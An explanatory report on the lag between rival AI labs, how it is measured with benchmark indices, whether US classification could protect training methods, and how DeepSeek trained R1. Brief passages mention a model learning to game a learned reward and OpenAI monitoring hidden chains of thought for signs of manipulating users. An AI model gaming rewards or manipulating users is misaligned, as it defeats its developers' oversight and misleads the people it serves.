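# How long rival labs take to reproduce frontier AI capabilities, and whether classification could buy time

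## What is the lag between AI labs, and why does it matter for secrecy?

In September 2024, OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good answers) to train this language model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a comparable model called R1.

The lag between rival AI labs was four months. The Soviet Union took four years, from 1945 to 1949, to match the first American atomic bomb. People who want the United States to guard its AI research as it once guarded the bomb hope to lengthen the AI lag from months to years. Whether secrecy can do that depends on how rivals catch up now.

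The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any AI system has publicly shown at a given date. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stood at or near it. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* put the two level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Both companies also have unreleased models that perform well above anything the public can use, according to an Axios report relayed by HuffPost Greece in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, and a comparison of public models misses these.

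A follower's *lag* is the number of months since the best system was as capable as the follower's is now. Suppose the best system scores 140 on some scale in January and 150 in September, and a rival reaches 140 in September. The rival's lag is eight months, and the *capability gap* is ten points. The rival's *catch-up time* is a third measure, the number of months it would need to get from 140 to 150 if the leader stopped improving. That could be less than eight months, since the rival can copy some of the leader's work, or more, if it has fewer chips.

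Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are its *weights*, and whoever has them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model such as R1, while a *closed* model such as o1 is available only through its developer's service or under the developer's terms. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers also differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, and the unpublished know-how behind these differences is called *algorithmic secrets*. A rival that lacks this know-how can sometimes compensate through *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires access to the other model's outputs but not to its weights.

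### What a lab can keep secret

A lab has three separate things to hide: the fact that a capability is possible, the method for producing it, and the finished weights.

Any public release or demonstration shows rivals that a capability is possible, so they know that money spent pursuing it will not be wasted and roughly what to aim for. A closed release directly reveals little else. Competitors may distil some of the capability from the model's outputs, but the weights stay on the developer's servers and the training method stays unpublished unless the developer describes it. An open-weight release makes the weights permanently available, since nobody can recall the copies, but recipients do not necessarily know how to train the next model. OpenAI released o1 without its weights or training method, while DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

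A government can try to protect the methods and weights behind companies' best models while still letting the companies sell them. But to hide what the models can do, it would have to stop their release.

### What classification is

Classifying information legally restricts it to people whom the government has cleared to see it. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules. An authorised official may classify something only after determining that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must also set a date or event that ends the classification. If the official cannot determine an earlier one, the default is ten years, which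 the official may extend to 25.

AI training methods would easily meet the order's subject-matter requirement, because the eligible categories include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". A lab's lawyers might be able to contest classification using two of the order's prohibitions. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

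Ownership is the harder obstacle, because the order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A training method that a private company developed with its own money does not obviously meet that test. Government contracts could bring some of these methods under the order. When a contractor or grantee produces something that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department in July 2025. But those contracts were meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and a customer who buys the use of a model does not ordinarily acquire the method used to train it.

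Congress removed the ownership problem for nuclear weapons by defining the secret by its subject, regardless of who did the work or paid for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept in revised form. The 1954 act, as reproduced by the CIA in *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), applies the category to "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the fissile material that bombs and reactors need), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without any official deciding to classify it. The act might well cover a weapon design produced by an AI model, but it would not cover a method for training the model, and an equivalent rule for AI would require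 a new statute.

A third instrument does reach private work, but only through patent applications. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can place a secrecy order on an application. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order. The power extends to inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, noted in discussing the 143 new orders of fiscal 2011. An order lasts one year and the government can renew it, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*. Renewed orders accumulate, and the Federation of American Scientists (2016) counted 5,680 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2016 and 5,792 two years later. Few new orders seem to fall on inventors with no government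 connection. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion among patent practitioners, gives 18 such orders for fiscal 2025, though this figure needs checking against the patent office's statistics. The main limit for AI is that the government cannot place an order on a training method if the lab never applies for a patent on it.

Most labs protect their methods as trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The company can sue anyone who steals it, and in serious cases the state can also prosecute the thief. The law does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently. The company can also publish its methods whenever it likes, a freedom it would lose under classification. Its researchers would then need clearances, and federal prosecutors could charge one who leaked a method to a friend at another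 lab. Neither trade secret law nor classification can stop a foreign researcher from working out the method independently.

### What governments had done by late 2026

As of late November 2026, no government is known to have classified a private lab's AI research. This is based mostly on American press coverage, where a secret order or a Chinese one might never appear.

The United States has kept its own part of the work secret. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 came with a classified annex, according to Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026). In June President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified process for testing AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".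 Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no authority for compulsory licensing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

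The voluntary framework was finished by its August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also found that the small Commerce Department centre that tests new AI models had stopped publishing its research.

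The government's most forceful step against particular models was to impose export controls, which restrict the transfer of a product or technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department reportedly imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho). The news agency AFP reported that this was the first time Washington had used export controls to get a frontier model withdrawn, according to a summary in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026). At the end of June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared such models' capabilities to nuclear weapons and justified tight control by the risk of theft. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI, but its six tasks, listed in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, concern law enforcement, coordination and legal advice.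 None of these measures makes a training method a state secret.

### The case for locking down the labs

The best-known argument for doing so came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the approach of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level). Its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, argued that protecting the algorithmic secrets behind a model was more urgent than protecting its weights. China would gain little from stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without the methods used to build it. Weights would become decisive once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then use it to develop its successors. But the methods for building such a model were already being developed in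 2024, at companies with the security of ordinary start-ups.

Aschenbrenner valued those methods at "10x-100x compute". The range follows from his estimate that algorithms were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so that a lab needs only about a third as much compute for the same result one year later (10^0.5 is roughly 3.2). At that rate, a rival cut off from all such improvements would need ten times the compute to keep up after two years, and a hundred times after four. He also expected gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold.

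By the same arithmetic, a rival that obtains or rediscovers every improvement four months late needs only 10^(0.5/3), or about 1.5, times the compute to keep up. The tenfold to hundredfold figure holds only if the secrets last two to four years and the rival finds no substitutes during that time. Aschenbrenner assumed something like this. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, because they had stopped publishing and academic researchers no longer contributed much at the frontier.

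Aschenbrenner also made an argument that does not depend on a steady rate. Labs were running short of text to train on, and he believed that a few breakthroughs, in reinforcement learning or in data that models generate themselves, would get them past this "data wall". He thought a country without those breakthroughs would be stuck no matter how many chips it had. He cited a precedent from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German physicists had got the measurement wrong and, with nothing to check it against, turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believed doomed their project.

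His evidence that labs leak is of mixed quality. He cited a US indictment alleging that a Google employee copied AI code into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them without being detected immediately. Much of the rest is insider testimony. He said that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, that there are almost no background checks, and that people talk at San Francisco parties. He also said friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly everyone on the paper for Google's Gemini model. A later case made the worry about spying harder to dismiss. In autumn 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence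 Force, cited the case when he called commercial and state espionage "realities", though he did not claim that a state was behind it.

Aschenbrenner still thought the secrets could be defended. He argued that perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms such as Jane Street keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thought companies could protect themselves against ordinary industrial spying but would need the government's help against a determined state, because the government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He listed measures including security clearances, research in rooms built for handling classified material, and data centres with no connection to outside networks. He granted that these would slow the work, but argued that America would do better to keep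 an advantage that grows at 90% of full speed than to have all of it stolen. In his view, a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's claims about the imminence of AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's argument about secrets could still hold if AGI takes longer, but it is more vulnerable to what happened with reasoning models. OpenAI showed o1, trained with the general kind of reinforcement learning he had named, three months after his essay, and DeepSeek's counterpart followed four months later. If the method leaked, he was right about the labs' security, and tighter controls might have delayed DeepSeek. But clearances and guarded rooms would have made little difference if DeepSeek's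 researchers worked out the method themselves, knowing from o1 that it was possible.

AI itself may make independent discovery even more likely. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk released in November 2026 that secrecy will protect less well than it used to, and HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない* gave as a reason that a rival equipped with AI may reach a hidden technology without stealing it. It is unclear what classification would gain if rivals arrive within months anyway.

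## How is the lag measured?

The four-month lag between o1 and R1 is the difference between their release dates. That method works only if the two models were about equally capable, and most models have no such close match. Evaluators therefore usually choose a set of tasks, run the leader's and the follower's models on them, and turn the results into one score per model on a common scale. Then they find the date on which the best system first reached the follower's score, and subtract it from the follower's release date or from today's date.

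Evaluators also have to decide who the follower is. When the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The two comparisons can therefore give different lags even if the evaluators agree on everything else.

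### Putting models on one scale

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. To combine results from several benchmarks, both organisations use item response theory, a method from psychological testing for comparing students on exam questions of differing difficulty. Here, AI models take the place of the students. Averaging the percentages would make a poor scale, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them.

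In CAISI's version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task. CAISI estimates all the θ and δ values together by finding those that best reproduce the observed results. A task that few models solve gets a high δ, so a model tested mostly on hard tasks is not penalized for its low success rate. CAISI then rescales the values so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings.

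The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from a model's overall score on each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, in which the expected score is roughly

σ(α(C − D))

with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope, which CAISI's formula lacks, is how sharply scores rise as models pass that level. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains where slopes come from. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, it separates models near that level very well and tells evaluators almost nothing about the others. A wider spread of questions covers more models but gives a noisier reading of each.

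Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way, using models tested on several of them to work out how the benchmarks compare. It set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so an ECI point, unlike a CAISI point, does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. Epoch AI noted that, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

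### Turning scores into dates

Converting a capability gap in points into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI found that it rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a lab had stayed four months behind the frontier as the pace increased, its gap would have grown from 2 points to almost 5.

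The conversion does not always give the published lag. Epoch AI reported that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, and that their average lag was four months. But at 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). Epoch also compared the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

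Most of the discrepancy comes from a lenient definition of catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best system was not significantly better than it. Epoch tested significance by bootstrapping, which means it drew random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the whole index for each sample. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, even if it was behind in the rest.

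The lag rose to six months when Epoch used the stricter, ordinary definition of a lag, which requires the open-weight model's own best estimate to be higher. The remaining month is probably there because the frontier rises in jumps. The first closed model to reach the follower's score usually overshoots it, which adds to the gap in points but not to the lag in time.

Six months is the better central estimate, and four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow. The lenient rule also makes it easier for a model to count as level when Epoch has fewer results for it, because its score then varies more between samples. Sparse data can therefore shorten the measured lag even if no follower has improved.

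Jumps also make it hard to measure a single model's lag, because a follower's score almost never equals an earlier leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) lists three remedies: count from the next leader above the follower, count from the next one below, or compare smooth lines fitted to both sides' results. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was 4.4 months behind by the first method, 5.3 by the second and 6.1 by the third. These figures used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, but the scores of the two American models on either side of it had also risen, and it still fell between them.

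The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so a measurement taken on release day catches the lag at its shortest. Epoch's average includes the days between releases too.

### Lag and catch-up time

The lag describes the past. Anyone deciding whether secrecy is worthwhile would rather know the catch-up time, and that requires a forecast.

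scaling01 made one by extending the trend of the best Chinese models. The target was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April 2026 and which scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The line reached 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of about nine to fourteen months. Measured backwards, Kimi K3's lag was only five or six. The two figures start from different dates (eight of the eleven months were still to come when Kimi K3 appeared), and the forecast assumes that Chinese labs will keep up their recent pace. They might not if the leader stopped, since some of that pace may come from the leader.

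*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this dependence. Let G be the capability gap. Each month the follower gains an amount a from its own research. It also gains δG through diffusion, meaning everything that reaches it from the leader, whether through papers, staff, distillation or theft. (This δ is a rate of diffusion and has nothing to do with CAISI's task difficulty.) If the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, and the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then

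lag = G₀ / (a + δG₀)

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The catch-up time is longer because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so diffusion slows and the follower's progress falls toward the speed of its own research. Dividing the second formula by the first gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. This ratio is 1 when nothing diffuses and grows without limit as the follower becomes more dependent on the leader.

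Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind and gaining 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. If a fifth of that progress is its own, then a is 0.23 points a month. Diffusion supplies the other 0.93, so it closes 11.7% of the gap each month. The lag is just under seven months, but if the leader stopped, the follower would need almost fourteen months to catch up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, both proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In a version of the calculation where AI speeds up research, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. But nobody has observed the twelve-month catch-up time, and if the true figure is eight months, diffusion's share is much smaller.

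The formulas also assume that the follower was only keeping pace with the leader. A follower that had been gaining through its own research could catch up in less time than its lag.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. A week later CAISI published results from its own tests, in which V4 Pro's performance was close to that of GPT-5, then about eight months old.

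CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in its comparison, 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). With CAISI's error margin of 28 points on each score, the factor is between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is about 60%.

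The gap was very uneven across the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |
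| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the huge difference in overall scores comes from the first three rows, each of which they considered open to question. CAISI ran only some of the cybersecurity tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

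CAISI's weighting strengthens their point. It gives the five subject areas equal weight, and the cybersecurity and abstract reasoning tests are each the only test in their area. PortBench is one of two software engineering tests. Together, these three tests account for half the total weight of the nine. The three mathematics tests together account for a fifth, and they barely distinguish the two models because both get nearly everything right.

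CAISI committed to its test suite before seeing the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests on which V4 Pro would do badly. It also ran the model on chips it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The cybersecurity score remains a weak point because it was still an estimate when CAISI republished V4 Pro's results in July.

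Brand and Lambert also criticised the simple software that evaluators use to give models access to tools. CAISI gave every model the same basic program and a fixed budget of text. Developers train their models to work in richer programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert argued that each model should be tested in the program that suits it. As an example of what simple set-ups miss, they cited Bun, a software project that had been moved from one programming language to another with a million changed lines. Benchmarks had suggested that models could not yet do this kind of work.

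Testing models with a common set-up is fair only if it handicaps them all equally, and small details can matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that this Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer. Better set-ups may not narrow the gap, though. Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead of open-weight ones than Brand suspects.

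Their last objection was that the ECI had shown a gap of only three to seven months since R1. But V4 Pro itself was about as far behind on the ECI as CAISI found. It scores 149.2 in Epoch AI's September data, and the first model to exceed that was GPT-5, which scores 150 and was released eight and a half months before V4 Pro. The two results are not fully independent, because CAISI and Epoch AI use some of the same benchmarks, but the ECI draws on many more.

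The lower figure is for a different model. Brand and Lambert were tracking the best open-weight model at each date, which on the ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 has 151 points, a level the frontier had first passed five months earlier, in November 2025. The uncertainty ranges of the two Chinese models overlap, so their order is not certain. Eight months is a sound estimate for V4 Pro, but it may overstate the lag of Chinese AI as a whole at that time.

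### Other sources of bias

The developer's two months and CAISI's eight differ partly because followers do better on public tests. A lab can download a public benchmark and build many practice tasks that resemble it, which will raise its model's score more than the model's general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call this easy in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Leading labs can do it too, so it distorts the measured lag only if followers do it more. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the leaders, but he rejects this as the explanation for their success. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

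V4 Pro's results only partly fit this. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are not public, but the gap was widest on the cybersecurity benchmark, which CAISI describes as public. DeepSeek may have put less effort into cybersecurity. Private tests also have the drawback that outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sound or the marking is fair.

The lag also depends on the skill tested. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar to a model from the previous December overall, but to one from February in cybersecurity. CAISI had changed its tests since May, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a second cybersecurity benchmark, so its two evaluations do not show whether the Chinese lag changed.

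Cloutier and colleagues think that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers train towards each one until nearly every model does well on it. They divide the history into eras, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that started the era. For the current era of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), they found that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They chose the benchmarks partly by taste and found the results an imperfect guide to usefulness. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for their own work.

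Averaging the times of completed catch-ups can also mislead, because it leaves out leads that nobody has closed yet. In October 2026, the average could include a lead that opened in January only if a rival had closed it within nine months. The slowest cases are missing most often from the latest period, which makes rivals seem to be speeding up. The ordinary lag avoids this problem because the frontier has already passed any level that a follower has reached. But it cannot show how long the leader's newest advance will last.

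Release dates, finally, are not the dates on which labs obtained a capability. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days, or about seven months, before releasing it. They put the equivalent delay for Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026. The correction is simple if both delays are known:

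lag between training dates = lag between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained. If a rival had matched it and released its own model only a month after training, the gap between the two training dates would have been six months longer than the gap between the release dates. Followers' delays between training and release are rarely public, so correcting for them usually involves guessing, and no correction is possible for models that labs deliberately withhold.

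The best start date depends on the question. A rival's response time is best counted from the day the leader first shows the capability, because the rival cannot copy a model it has never heard of. For a government that wants to know how long its labs will have a capability to themselves, the end of training is a better start date, because those labs can use the model before anyone outside knows it exists.

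## How long did rivals take to reproduce reasoning models?

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the outline of the method. During large-scale reinforcement learning, the model had learned to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when it got stuck. Two charts showed its accuracy rising steadily, one with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other with the compute the model used while answering.

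Both charts used the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), a test for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier, non-reasoning OpenAI model, solved 9.3% of the 2024 questions on the first attempt. o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%.

A competitor who read this knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that more of it worked better, and roughly how much there was to gain. OpenAI did not disclose how it scored the model's attempts, which problems it trained on, or which algorithm adjusted the weights. It published the raw chains of thought for a few sample problems, but showed users only a summary written by the model.

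OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to check the chain for signs that the model was manipulating a user, so it could not train the chain to look presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival who wanted to train a model on o1's reasoning would have needed the chains themselves, since the answers and summaries leave out most of the reasoning.

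### The first seven rivals

DeepSeek (2024) put a competitor, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, online on 20 November, 69 days after the release of o1-preview. It claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. Like OpenAI, it published a chart showing that accuracy on AIME rose as the model wrote longer chains. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read the whole chain of thought as the model produced it, so anyone could now study long chains from a reasoning model even if OpenAI kept its own hidden.

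| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | No |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 | Yes |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | No |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | No |
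| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | No |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | No |

Each date is when a model first appeared in public, and time zones can shift it by a day. Six companies had released a reasoning model within five and a half months of o1-preview. The first two were Chinese, although Google and Anthropic had far better access to chips. But the order of release does not show who first knew how to build one.

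Early rival reasoning models were good at only a narrow range of tasks. The programmer Simon Willison called QwQ-32B-Preview clearly inspired by o1 (Willison (2024), in *QwQ*). It did well on mathematics, but The Decoder reported that it switched between languages, got caught in loops and struggled with tasks needing common sense.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's full model, R1, is the best documented of the seven. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described its training in *DeepSeek-R1*, a preprint released with the model in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version with more detail on data and costs appeared in *Nature* that September.

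DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. It then gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, and the program scored the answer 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded responses that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separate, marked parts.

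This scheme did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check with a program. It also chose not to use a second neural network to score responses, because it had found that during long training a model tends to learn to produce responses that score higher without being better.

The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes to the weights was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 16), and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then gives answer i an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

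Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that all 16 answers follow the required format and 4 are correct. The correctness reward has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

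Training then changes the weights so as to increase

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability when the answer was written. This ratio starts at 1. Making a correct answer more probable raises J, and so does making a wrong answer less probable. The clip function limits how much any one answer can raise J. In the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a correct answer could keep raising J until it was 11 times as probable as before. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets how much that drift lowers J.

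PPO, the older standard algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, needs a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. GRPO was useful but probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning. If GRPO had been secret, a rival could have used PPO instead, with more memory and compute.

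DeepSeek first used only this recipe, without giving the model examples of good reasoning to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length, and it checked and revised its work more often. The word "wait" was almost absent from its reasoning early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

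To turn R1-Zero into a product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It made these by having R1-Zero solve problems, keeping the correct solutions, and having human annotators and an earlier DeepSeek model tidy them up. DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning, trained on about 800,000 examples (about 600,000 of them correct solutions generated by the model from the previous stage), and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

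These extra stages added little mathematical ability, and trial and error with an automatic checker had already produced most of what made o1 remarkable. The score on AIME 2024 fell to 59.0% after training on the readable examples and had recovered to 79.8% by the end, barely above R1-Zero's. The large gain was in general conversation, where R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero.

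### R1's results and cost

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 49.2% | 48.9% |
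| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two models' scores do not come from identical tests.

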